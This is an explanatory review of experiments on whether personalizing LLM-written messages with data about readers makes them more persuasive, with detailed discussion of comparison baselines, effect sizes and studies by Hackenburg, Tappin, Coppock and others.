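# Does Personalization Make Language Models More Persuasive, and How Can It Be Measured?

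## What personalization means and what to compare it with

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change people's opinions. In controlled experiments, people who read a short argument from a model, or discuss an issue with one for several minutes, move somewhat closer on average to the position it argued for. Personalization means using information about a person, such as their age, party, personality, stated opinion or past conversations, to change what a model says to them. In politics and advertising, where the information is mostly demographic or political, this is called microtargeting. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) traces much of the public worry about microtargeting to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that used Facebook data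 from 50 million voters to target advertisements during the 2016 US presidential election. LLMs make microtargeting far cheaper, because a model can write a new message for every recipient in seconds.

Researchers still disagree about how much personal information adds to a model's persuasiveness. If this information makes a model more persuasive, the danger grows with the amount of data a company or campaign holds, and limits on that data would reduce it. If a message written for everyone works just as well, such limits achieve little, and the concern shifts to the model's general persuasive power and who may use it. Such data already exist for many users. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) point out in *Personalized to Persuade* that ChatGPT and Claude store facts about a user's background and use them to tailor answers.

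### Kinds of personalization

Studies give models very different information about the people they try to persuade. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each American participant, drawn from a list of ten: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. They chose facts that a campaign could find in a voter database. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used psychological profiles, including personality traits, in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a much larger British project, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave models each participant's opinion on the issue, as a score from 0 to 100, and the reasons they had written for it.

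Chat history is another source of personal data, and the closest to how commercial chatbots now work. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier sessions, another received a summary of a long intake questionnaire, and a third received neither. Chatbots can also use physiological data. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a virtual-reality headset to send a chatbot the wearer's heart rate and pupil size while the two argued. Unlike a profile fixed beforehand, these signals can capture changes within one person from minute to minute as well as differences between people.

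Researchers disagree about which data make for a fair test of personalization. When Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage for demographic targeting, Teeny and Matz objected that the test should have used richer psychological characteristics instead of simple demographics. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race, age and gender do shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have this information but seldom have personality scores. They also agreed that their result did not rule out gains from other data or methods. Both arguments have merit, and a null result for one kind of data is only weak evidence about another.

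The method of personalization matters as well as the data. The simplest method is to put the personal facts into the prompt, the text instructions that a model receives before it answers. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried two more elaborate methods. One was fine-tuning, or further training, on example conversations, about half of which contained personal information. The other used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn the main model drafted 12 or 20 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The team randomized whether the reward model had access to the person's data, to compare selection with and without it.

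Studies also differ in how much of the message they personalize. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to choose arguments, tone and style to suit the person, but not to mention the facts it had been given about them. Yazan and colleagues instead had their assistant openly name the person's field of work or hobby and draw analogies from it, while keeping the underlying arguments the same for everyone. They call this contextualization. A review, *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, proposes sorting studies by the source and type of data, the complexity of the approach and how the message reaches the person, and two experiments on "personalization" may differ in all of these.

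### The personalization gain

Whatever the data and the method, the added value of personalization is a difference between two averages:

$$\text{personalization gain} = \bar{Y}_{\text{personalized}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{strong generic}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is a group's mean outcome, for instance their average agreement with a policy after reading a message. A generic message is one produced without advance information about the recipient. The strong generic message is the most persuasive generic message the tester can obtain with the same model and effort. A gain of zero means that the personal information added nothing, and a negative gain means that tailoring made the message less persuasive. On a 0 to 100 attitude scale, the gain is measured in percentage points (pp), each equal to one point on the scale.

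The subtraction is only meaningful if the two groups were alike to begin with. Random assignment, in which chance alone decides who gets which version, makes them alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The groups will still differ somewhat by chance. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate would typically be from the true value because of this if researchers repeated the study many times. A 95% confidence interval (CI) extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. A *P* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when *P* is below 0.05.

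Pooling all their methods, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate the effect of personalization at +0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Detecting an effect that small takes a very large sample. Suppose that answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 25 points, and that 500 people receive each version. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.6 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.1 points either side of the estimate, seven times the size of the pooled effect. The study would have the customary 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only if the true difference were at least about 4.4 points. Adjusting for each person's opinion before the message makes the estimate more precise, sometimes much more, but a study with a few hundred people per version will still miss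 a half-point gain nearly every time.

Most of the experiments discussed here were also preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their hypotheses and planned analysis before they had the results. Researchers can still depart from a preregistered plan, but readers can see where they did. Hackenburg and Margetts, for example, disclosed that they had added three background variables to their planned models to gain precision.

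### What other comparisons answer

The experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts shows how much the measured effect of a tailored message depends on the comparison. They randomly assigned 8,587 people to read no message, a generic message, a message tailored to their real attributes, or a message tailored to attributes they did not have. Averaged over four political issues, the generic message moved opinion by 6.20 pp relative to no message, the correctly tailored one by 4.83 pp, and the wrongly tailored one by 3.12 pp. The correctly tailored message therefore moved opinion 1.71 pp more than the wrongly tailored one (*P* = 0.152) but 1.37 pp less than the generic one (*P* = 0.226), and only this last difference estimates the personalization gain.

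Comparing a personalized message with no message tests whether the message as a whole persuades. The measured effect includes whatever the model would have achieved without personalization. The same is true when the control group chats about an unrelated topic, though then both groups at least spend time talking to a chatbot. Such studies cause confusion when they describe their treatment as personalized. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) cites an experiment in which personalized conversations raised charitable donations compared with non-personalized conversations on a different subject. Because the topic and the personalization both differed, the experiment cannot show which of them raised donations. Yazan and colleagues make a related criticism of well-known work on conspiracy beliefs, in which every treatment conversation was personalized and there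 was no generic version for comparison.

Comparing a model with a human persuader tests whether the model is more persuasive than that person, so the result depends heavily on who the person is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than randomly chosen laypeople by 8.2 percentage points and more persuasive than elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When they limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. A model can therefore out-persuade people because it writes more and faster, without knowing anything about its audience.

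In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged short debates in which participants faced either a human or GPT-4, and the opponent either did or did not know six facts about them. In the headline result, GPT-4 with the facts had 81.2% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human without them. That comparison mixes the effect of replacing a human with the effect of supplying the facts. Isolating the effect of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article called that difference significant (*P* = 0.04). In September 2026 the team published an *Author Correction* for a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds (95% CI −2.9% to +127.6%, *P* = 0.07), which is compatible with a large gain or none.

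Wrongly targeted messages can test whether an accurate match between message and reader matters, as opposed to some side effect of asking a model to tailor. Hackenburg and Margetts included them largely for this reason. But a mismatch can put people off, and then the accurate version does better by avoiding a penalty. For messages about NATO, accurate tailoring beat wrong targeting by 4.66 pp but still fell 2.75 pp short of the generic message. The size of any penalty also depends on how wrong the targeting is. Caffier and colleagues built their false profiles from opposites, so an older, right-leaning, religious man would see a charity appeal written for a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman. They found a penalty for false personalization in one of their two experiments and a gain from accurate personalization in the other, which is a good reason to measure the two effects separately.

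A weak generic message is the most treacherous baseline, because the study looks correctly designed. The measured difference then has two parts:

$$\bar{Y}_{\text{personalized}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{weak generic}} = \text{gain} + (\bar{Y}_{\text{strong generic}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{weak generic}})$$

The part in brackets has nothing to do with the recipient, and it can easily be larger than the other part. In the British project, telling a model to argue with facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive, added 2.29 percentage points, over five times the project's estimate for personalization. A tester who improves only the personalized prompt will therefore find an apparent gain from personalization even if the personal data are useless.

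A personalized version needs instructions about how to use the data, and those instructions may unintentionally change the model's behaviour by themselves. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, the memory-based chatbot had no memories to draw on in the first session, yet its users were already less inclined to take its advice than users of the ordinary chatbot, by 0.35 standard deviations. The team suggests that the personalization instructions, which the ordinary chatbot lacked, may explain the difference. Wei and colleagues also removed the data and the instruction together in their main experiment, but they had separated them in a preliminary test. Judges in that test saw adaptation to the user's emotional state in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, 15.1% when it had only the instruction and 2.8% when it had only the data. Personalization can also change the length of answers.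 In the study by Yazan and colleagues, contextualized answers were about 21 words longer than the plain ones.

Caffier and colleagues came closer to a clean comparison by using the same prompt throughout and deleting only the line about the audience for the generic version. However, the shared prompt may not have been a strong one. Hackenburg and Margetts also didn't search for the best generic prompt, although they called that condition "best message". This matters less in their case because their estimated gain from personalization was already below zero, and a stronger generic message would only have lowered it further.

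### Conversations change what "generic" means

A generic version of a single written message is produced without any information about the reader. In a conversation, even a generic chatbot gets such information from the first reply. Someone who writes that a carbon tax would ruin their haulage business has disclosed an opinion, a reason and an occupation, and any competent chatbot will respond to all three. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) included a condition in which GPT-4 conducted a motivational interview, a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The personalization in this condition came entirely from what participants brought up.

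An experiment that compares conversations with and without a profile therefore measures only the added effect of giving the model data in advance, because the model can adapt during the conversation in both groups. If people state their opinions and reasons within a turn or two, giving the model the same information beforehand may add very little, even when responding to it is a large part of what persuades them. A small gain from the profile is thus weak evidence that adaptation is useless.

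Comparing a conversation with a fixed message does not isolate the effect of adaptation either. In the British project, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 percentage points further than a 200-word message from the same model, but the conversation also involved more text, more time and more effort from the participant. A tester would need to compare it with a conversation of the same length in which the model ignores what the person says, and few people would continue such a conversation for long.

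It is hard to predict whether advance data should help more in dialogue or in static messages. Hackenburg and Margetts thought the gain might be larger in dialogue. A longer exchange offers more chances to use a fact, but it also gives the generic model more chances to pick up the same facts from the conversation. The answer probably depends on whether the data are things people readily mention, as they do their party and occupation but not their heart rate.

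### Outcomes and scales

Researchers measure persuasion in three main ways. Attitude change is the shift in a person's stated agreement with a position, measured either from before to after the message or relative to a control group. Rated persuasiveness is how convincing the person judges a message to be, which can rise without any change of attitude, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) notes. Behavioural outcomes are choices, purchases or donations. Caffier and colleagues collected both ratings and behaviour. Participants rated six charity posts, could like or dislike them, and divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. Using real money makes the outcome harder to fake, but giving up ten cents is only a small sacrifice.

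These measures can give different results within a single study. Yazan and colleagues asked people to judge a fictional flood-defence budget, first after reading expert advice and again after an AI assistant had argued against it. With a neutral tone, contextualization reduced the assistant's effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but it made no detectable difference to people's decisions. With every version of the assistant, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved the budget then rejected it.

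Studies also express their results in different units. Percentage points are the easiest to read if the scale runs from 0 to 100. To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the difference by a standard deviation, which gives Cohen's *d*, a standardized effect size. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, then *d* = 0.10 corresponds to 2.5 points. Akbulut and colleagues used the standard deviation that remained after their model had accounted for stable differences between people, which gives larger values of *d* than using the standard deviation of all answers.

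Odds ratios need the most care. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. In the headset experiment, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when the chatbot received their bodily signals, and in 12 of 46 when it did not. That is 53% against 26%, about double. The odds are 25 to 22 and 12 to 34, or 1.14 and 0.35, and their ratio is 3.2. An odds ratio of 3.2 here therefore means about twice the share, and the average shift behind it was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale. Only 24 people took part, so all of these figures are rough. The 81.2% increase in odds reported by Salvi and colleagues likewise amounted to only 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in a simpler analysis of the same debates.

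Misreadings of this kind find their way into later research. When Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, planned their sample size, they took the 81.2% as an increase in the probability of persuasion due to personalization. It is an increase in odds, and the comparison is with human opponents. They converted it with a standard formula, in which OR is the odds ratio:

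$$d = \ln(\text{OR}) \times \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\pi}$$

An odds ratio of 1.812 gives *d* = 0.33. The corrected odds ratio comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data, 1.487, gives about 0.22. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect size, detecting the smaller effect would take more than twice as many participants.

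## How much targeting could gain in principle

Personal information can make a persuader more effective only if the best message differs from person to person. If a single message works best on everybody, a persuader who knows the whole audience well will send the same message as one who knows nothing about it. Hackenburg and Margetts make the same point about microtargeting, which relies on different groups responding differently to different messages. Statisticians call such differences heterogeneity, and their size limits how much personalization can add.

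For a fixed set of messages, a short formula gives the limit. Let $\tau_i(m)$ be the effect of message $m$ on person $i$, compared with no message, and let $E_i$ mean the average over people. The largest possible gain is then

$$G_{\max} = E_i\big[\max_m \tau_i(m)\big] - \max_m E_i\big[\tau_i(m)\big]$$

The first term is the average effect when each person gets the message that works best on them. The second is the average effect when everyone gets the best generic message, the one with the highest average effect. The difference can't be negative, because a targeter can always send everyone that message. It is zero when one message is best for everybody.

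Suppose an audience consists of two equal groups, and a campaign has two messages that move them by these amounts, in points:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Message B | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The best generic message is A, which gains 6 points. Perfect targeting sends A to Group 1 and B to Group 2 and gains 7.5 points, 1.5 more than the generic message. A real campaign has to guess people's groups from imperfect data. If it misplaces a quarter of the people in each group, Group 1 moves by 6.75 points on average and Group 2 by 6.25, or 6.5 overall. These errors remove two thirds of the 1.5-point gain from targeting, because each misplaced person moves 4 points less on average. If the campaign misplaces 37.5% of each group, it does no better than it would by sending A to everyone, and with more errors it does worse.

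Now suppose that B moves Group 2 by only 3 points instead of 7. A is then the better message in both groups, so targeting gains nothing, even though A still moves Group 1 twice as far as Group 2. Differences in how persuadable people are can help a campaign decide whom to contact, but tailoring the message to each group helps only if the best message differs between groups.

Researchers cannot apply the formula to individuals, because they cannot observe how the same person would respond to A and to B separately. Instead, they estimate average effects within groups and calculate the gain from targeting those groups. The result depends on which groups they choose, since extraverts and introverts may respond differently even if Democrats and Republicans respond alike.

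### When a model can write new messages

The formula also assumes a fixed set of messages. That suited older research, where Argyle and colleagues point out that conclusions about customization depended on the quality of the prewritten messages and the rules for matching them to people. A language model can write new messages, so it could exceed a limit computed for a fixed set.

In the two-group example, a model might write a message C that moves Group 2 by 10 points and Group 1 by only 1. The best generic message is still A, at 6 points, but perfect targeting now gains 9, so the value of knowing people's groups doubles to 3 points. Or the model might write a message D that combines the best arguments of A and B and moves Group 1 by 8 points and Group 2 by 7. If the choice is among A, B and D, the best generic message and perfect targeting both gain 7.5 points, so knowing people's groups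 adds nothing. New messages can raise the gain from perfect targeting or the gain from the best generic message, and only experiments can show which rises more. Evidence from before language models is still useful because it shows how much people differ in their responses to ordinary persuasive messages.

### Evidence from political advertising

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such differences during the 2016 US presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned participants to watch either current campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. Everyone then rated the candidates on a five-point scale and said how they would vote. In total, they ran 59 experiments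 on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

The average advertisement moved ratings by 0.05 points in the intended direction, equivalent to 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The team used a meta-analysis, which pools results statistically, to separate real variation from sampling error. They estimated that the standard deviation of the true effects across experiments was 0.07 points for ratings and 2 percentage points for vote intentions. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. It also didn't matter much whether an advertisement attacked or promoted a candidate, who had paid for it, or whether the viewer lived in a battleground state.

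Three of Coppock and colleagues' four formal tests found no significant variation in the advertisements' effects. (Later errata corrected one of these *P* values from a misprinted 0.96 to 0.0961 and changed none of the conclusions.) The fourth test, of candidate ratings broken down by party and battleground state, found clear variation (*P* = 0.0002), with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. That is small on a five-point scale but three times the average effect. Some of this variation reflects differences between advertisements, which a campaign could exploit without targeting by showing everyone a better one. Judging by these figures, targeting could still double a very small effect but is unlikely to produce a large one.

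The study's best evidence for matching is that advertisements on the Democratic side moved Democrats' ratings by 0.11 points, while those on the Republican side moved them by −0.03. Republicans showed no such pattern. A campaign cannot use this comparison between the parties' advertisements, because it chooses only among messages on its own side. Hillary Clinton's campaign, for example, would not have run advertisements for Donald Trump.

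The study's surveys were short, so they did not measure personality, moral values or interest in politics. The study also tested only the most prominent advertisements of a presidential race, about candidates whom most viewers already knew well.

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) obtained a better result for targeting in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. They searched for the best message for each kind of person, rather than asking whether people respond differently to the advertisements campaigns happen to run. MIT News describes the study's two phases in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. In the first, more than 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video advertisements about it. The two policies were a universal basic income and an immigration bill called the US Citizenship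 Act of 2021. A machine-learning model used the responses to predict which advertisement would work best on a person, given one to four of that person's characteristics. In the second phase, over 5,000 new participants saw either the basic information, a random advertisement, the advertisement that had performed best overall in the first phase, or the one the model had picked for them.

This comes close to estimating the formula. The best performer from the first phase is a strong generic message, and testing on new participants guards against overfitting, in which a targeting rule exploits chance patterns in the data that produced it. The targeted advertisements were about 70% more effective than the best single one, but the advantage varied greatly between the two policies. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to a 2024 summary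 by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Because the 70% is a ratio, the gain is only a small number of points if the best single message has a small effect.

Targeting on several characteristics worked no better than targeting on one, such as party. Party may already capture most of the relevant differences, or each added characteristic may split the first-phase sample into smaller groups, making the model's predictions noisier so that it assigns more people the wrong message.

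In a second experiment, the team used targeting to choose which issues to raise with each person, aiming to move people's general views to the left. Targeting clearly beat untested advertisements, but the team found no evidence that it beat showing everyone a single pretested advertisement, so in that setting finding a good message helped more than matching messages to people.

Other evidence also suggests that testing messages helps. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns had run on 617 of their own advertisements, with over 500,000 respondents. According to a summary by PoliSciData, common theories had limited power to predict which advertisements would persuade. Campaign staff are unlikely to do better by instinct. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* argues that people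 are bad at discounting their own reaction to an advertisement when they judge how it will affect people unlike them. If so, many generic messages are much weaker than they could be, and anyone who tests messages on a broad sample can get some of the apparent advantage of data-driven targeting.

### Evidence from psychology

The best-known case for psychological targeting comes from commerce. In 2017 Matz, Kosinski and colleagues published field experiments on Facebook that reached over 3.5 million people. According to *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, they predicted users' personalities, mainly extraversion and openness to experience, and showed them advertisements written to fit. The matched advertisements had more effect on what people bought. Purchases are more convincing evidence than survey answers, and the predictions must have been accurate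 enough to be useful.

Eckles and colleagues (2018) objected that Facebook had not assigned people to the advertisements at random. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook's software decides which members of it see each advertisement and favours those predicted to respond. People who saw a matched advertisement may therefore have already differed from those who saw a mismatched one. The enormous sample reduces random error but not this bias. Matching may well have worked, but the experiments cannot show how much of the difference in purchases it caused.

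Psychologists have also run hundreds of experiments on matching messages to people. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experimental tests, with 206,482 participants, of motivational matching, which means fitting a message to people's goals, needs or values. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress networking to people who want contacts and the benefit to society to altruists. Matching increased persuasion by an average of *r* = 0.20 (95% CI 0.18 to 0.22), where *r* is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Earlier reviews of other kinds of matching, such as by age or by beliefs about risk, had mostly found averages below 0.10.

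An *r* of 0.20 corresponds to Cohen's *d* of about 0.41, or roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. That is more than twenty times the pooled estimate of 0.43 points from the British experiments with conversational AI. But much of the research behind the 0.20 correlation did not test the value of personal data. Effects were larger when researchers matched a message to its context than when they matched it to the individual. Advertising chocolate by its taste and yoghurt by its health benefits, for example, matches the message to the context and requires no information about the customer. Effects were also larger when researchers created a motivation, for example by first getting people to think about their ties to others, than when they measured one that people already had.

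The choice of comparison message mattered too. Matching looked most effective against messages that conflicted with people's motivations, but that comparison combines the benefit of matching with the harm of mismatching. If the harm accounts for most of the difference, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues point out, a single generic message might work about as well at lower cost. Generic messages also tend to suit the average audience member already. Mass advertising in the United States, for instance, commonly appeals to individualistic values.

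Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, measured the benefit of a match and the penalty for a mismatch separately. They showed each of 1,101 Americans, spread evenly across the political spectrum, one of three advertisements for a fictional charity working on crime and relations with the police. The advertisements made a liberal, a conservative or a politically neutral appeal. The regression results imply that, compared with the neutral advertisement, the liberal one improved strong liberals' attitudes to the charity by about 0.2 standard deviations, while the conservative one worsened them by about 1.3. Among strong conservatives, the conservative advertisement improved attitudes by about 0.35 standard deviations and the liberal one worsened them by about 0.8.

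The same results allow a rough estimate of how much targeting could gain. The best possible use of all three advertisements would improve average attitudes by only about 0.06 standard deviations compared with showing everyone the neutral version. It would reserve the partisan versions for people at least about one standard deviation from the political centre. Showing the liberal version to everyone left of centre and the conservative version to everyone right of centre would produce attitudes about 0.67 standard deviations better than the reverse assignment, but about 0.05 worse than the neutral version, because people near the centre dislike both partisan versions. The penalty for a mismatch would probably be smaller with subtler tailoring, since these advertisements described their goals in openly political terms.

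### Why the two literatures disagree

Political scientists tend to doubt that targeting adds much. *Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) states that research on political advertisements consistently finds small and uniform effects. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) calls research on whether such targeting works "relatively scarce and scattered". Some psychologists consider it nearly settled that targeting works. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) describes the persuasive benefits of microtargeting as "well-established".

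The choice of comparison message is probably the main reason for this disagreement. Many psychological experiments compare a matched message with a mismatched one, rather than with the single message that works best overall. The charity experiment found a large effect on the first comparison and almost none on the second, with the same people and the same advertisements. Psychologists also often write their messages as opposites, one for each type of person, which makes the ranking of messages likely to differ between groups. In the two-group example, these designs would test A and B but not D.

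Outcomes and topics also differ. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) used people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement was, and even on that measure its effects were "rather small". Coppock and colleagues asked about votes and about famous politicians. Attitudes to an unfamiliar product or charity are easier to change, so messages about them can differ more in how well they persuade. The two fields may also differ in which results get published. Coppock and colleagues reported every experiment they ran, and they suspect that the literature as a whole exaggerates heterogeneity because journals prefer evidence of difference.

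The psychologists' best reply is that people's responses may differ more by motives and values than by age or party, and the political experiments mostly did not measure motives or values. The higher average effect of motivational matching supports this only weakly, because the comparison draws on reviews of experiments with very different designs.

None of this accounts for the immigration result of Tappin and colleagues, who compared targeting with a pretested message for everyone and still found a large relative advantage for targeting. So on some issues the best message differs between groups, and knowing a single ordinary fact about a person can be enough to exploit the difference. This is harder to do outside an experiment. David Rand, a co-author, told MIT News that a company selling products on Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, while a political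 campaign has much more trouble finding out whose mind it changed.

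## Experiments with single written messages

Tappin and colleagues could only match people with existing advertisements. Hackenburg and Margetts ran the first large test of a model that writes a new message for each reader. The University of Oxford (2024) illustrated the idea with two imaginary voters who would get very different messages: a 28-year-old liberal woman with a degree and no religion, and a 61-year-old religious conservative man with only a high school education.

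### GPT-4 with and without the reader's traits

Hackenburg and Margetts recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first filled in a form about themselves. For those due to receive a tailored message, a web application picked one, three, five, seven or nine of their traits at random and inserted them into a prompt as the attributes of "Person X". GPT-4 then wrote the message on the spot, following the prompt's instruction to produce an argument of around 200 words that would persuade this person to take a certain position. The prompt for the generic version listed no traits and called for an argument that would persuade "a person". The wrongly targeted version used the tailoring prompt with false traits.

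Each participant read about one of four issues, chosen at random, and then answered five questions about it. Of the 8,587 participants, about 64% were assigned an accurately targeted message, 16% a generic one, 10% a wrongly targeted one and 10% no message. Only about 340 people per issue were assigned a generic message, which limits how precisely the study could measure the personalization gain. The effects below are in percentage points relative to no message. The confidence intervals in the last column are approximate, calculated from the reported *P* values.

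| Issue | Wrongly targeted | Accurately targeted | Generic | Accurate minus generic (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.03 | 8.02 | 6.37 | +1.65 (−0.7 to +4.0) |
| Sanctions on China | 4.21 | 7.29 | 11.94 | −4.65 (within −7.4 to −1.9) |
| Support for NATO | 0.96 | 5.62 | 8.37 | −2.75 (−5.4 to −0.1) |
| Renewable energy | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.07 | −0.66 (−2.8 to +1.5) |
| All four | 3.12 | 4.83 | 6.20 | −1.37 (−3.6 to +0.85) |

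In the pooled results, accurately targeted messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness from generic or wrongly targeted ones, but generic messages were significantly more persuasive than wrongly targeted ones (*P* = 0.016). On China and NATO, GPT-4's accurately targeted messages were significantly less persuasive than its generic ones, with effects 40% and 33% smaller, respectively.

Targeted messages did better only on digital privacy, where the messages argued against stronger privacy rights. But on that issue, messages tailored to false traits worked exactly as well as those tailored to true ones. If the tailored messages really were better, the reason was probably something in the tailoring prompt rather than the fit between message and reader. The renewable energy results are very weak evidence either way, because support was already extremely high and no version detectably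 changed opinion.

### What size of gain the study excludes

"Not statistically different" means that the data are compatible with a gain of zero, but also with a range of other values, so the result does not show that the two messages were equally persuasive. The pooled *P* value for accurate targeting against the generic message was 0.226, which puts the estimate of −1.37 points about 1.21 standard errors from zero. The standard error is therefore about 1.13 points, and the 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about −3.6 to +0.85 points.

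Gains above about 0.85 points are therefore hard to reconcile with the data. A gain of that size would be 14% of the generic message's effect, so the study is good evidence against a large average advantage. A 70% advantage, such as Tappin and colleagues found for advertisements, would have been more than four points. However, the later British estimate of 0.43 points for conversations is well inside the interval. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, would have failed for a margin of half a point.

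The upper end of the study's confidence interval is low partly because its estimate happened to be negative. With an estimate of zero and the same standard error, the interval would have reached 2.2 points. If the true gain were one point, a study this precise would find a statistically significant result only about one time in seven.

The results also vary across the four issues, which is a further reason for caution. If the true difference were the same for every issue, averaging the four estimates would give a standard error of roughly 0.6. The reported *P* value implies nearly twice that, probably because the pooling method allowed for real variation between issues. Four issues are a limited basis for estimating that variation. A rougher calculation, which treats them as a sample of all the issues a campaign might raise, gives an interval of −5.9 to +2.7 points for the average gain. The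 study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about GPT-4 on these four issues, but less about political messages in general.

### Why the traits did not help

If the traits were useful, messages that used more of them should have been more persuasive. Each additional trait increased the effect by 0.13 points on average, which was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.20), and estimates for individual issues ranged from −0.27 for NATO to 0.37 for China. This is weak evidence against a benefit, because going from one trait to nine at this rate would add about one point, and the confidence interval for that total reaches about 2.6. A direct comparison of one-trait and nine-trait messages also found no significant difference (*P* = 0.805), and no single trait was significantly more useful than the others. Apart from a difference by age, the effect of tailoring was similar across the subgroups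 examined.

GPT-4 may have barely tailored its messages. Hackenburg and Margetts asked participants what sort of person would find the message persuasive. People who read accurately targeted messages were only 4.3 points more likely than those who read the generic message to say it would persuade someone somewhat similar to themselves. Teeny and Matz objected that the model had not personalized enough, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed that the evidence of personalization was marginal, though statistically significant.

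Weak tailoring can explain a gain near zero, but not the losses on China and NATO. Two of the explanations that Hackenburg and Margetts suggest fit those losses better. GPT-4 may have been wrong about what particular groups of Americans believe. It may also have reduced each group to its most common opinion, a known side effect of training models on human feedback, and so written to a stereotype. Readers who belong to the party being stereotyped but don't hold the stereotypical views could find such a message off-putting. The remaining explanation is that the best case for a policy often has nothing to do with who is reading, in which case appealing to the reader's traits leaves less room for better arguments. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

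The messages date from July 2023. Hackenburg and Margetts called their result a likely lower bound and expected later models or other methods to do better. The later British estimate for conversations was positive but small. In a November 2026 paper, Wei and colleagues still summarized the large studies as finding that personalization added little over strong generic prompts.

### Tailored messages beside conversations

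In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments comparing a generic message, a tailored message and two kinds of conversation. One was about immigration (1,862 people) and the other about teachers bringing their social and political views into school classrooms (1,819 people). The samples roughly matched the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. People with neutral views were supposed to receive a message arguing for a randomly chosen side, but a programming error gave all of those in the immigration experiment the liberal side.

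For the tailored message, GPT-4 received the person's answers to many background questions, including their income, marital status, city, party and religion. Like Hackenburg and Margetts, the team told it not to mention these facts. Both the generic and the tailored prompts cast GPT-4 as an expert in persuasive messages and gave it a series of steps to work through. In the six-turn conversations, GPT-4 either argued directly or conducted a motivational interview. Control participants read or chatted about board games.

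The team predicted that the generic message would be the least persuasive, the tailored message second, the direct argument third and the interview the most persuasive. The results did not resemble this ranking. Most versions moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, tailoring had no clear advantage over the generic message, and the interview was often the weakest, with no significant effect on immigration attitudes. The results were much the same for people's willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for.

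Only the comparison between the two written messages isolates the effect of giving GPT-4 information about the person in advance. GPT-4 had the person's background in both kinds of conversation, so comparing a conversation with the generic message measures the combined effect of the background information and the dialogue. Even together, they weren't clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

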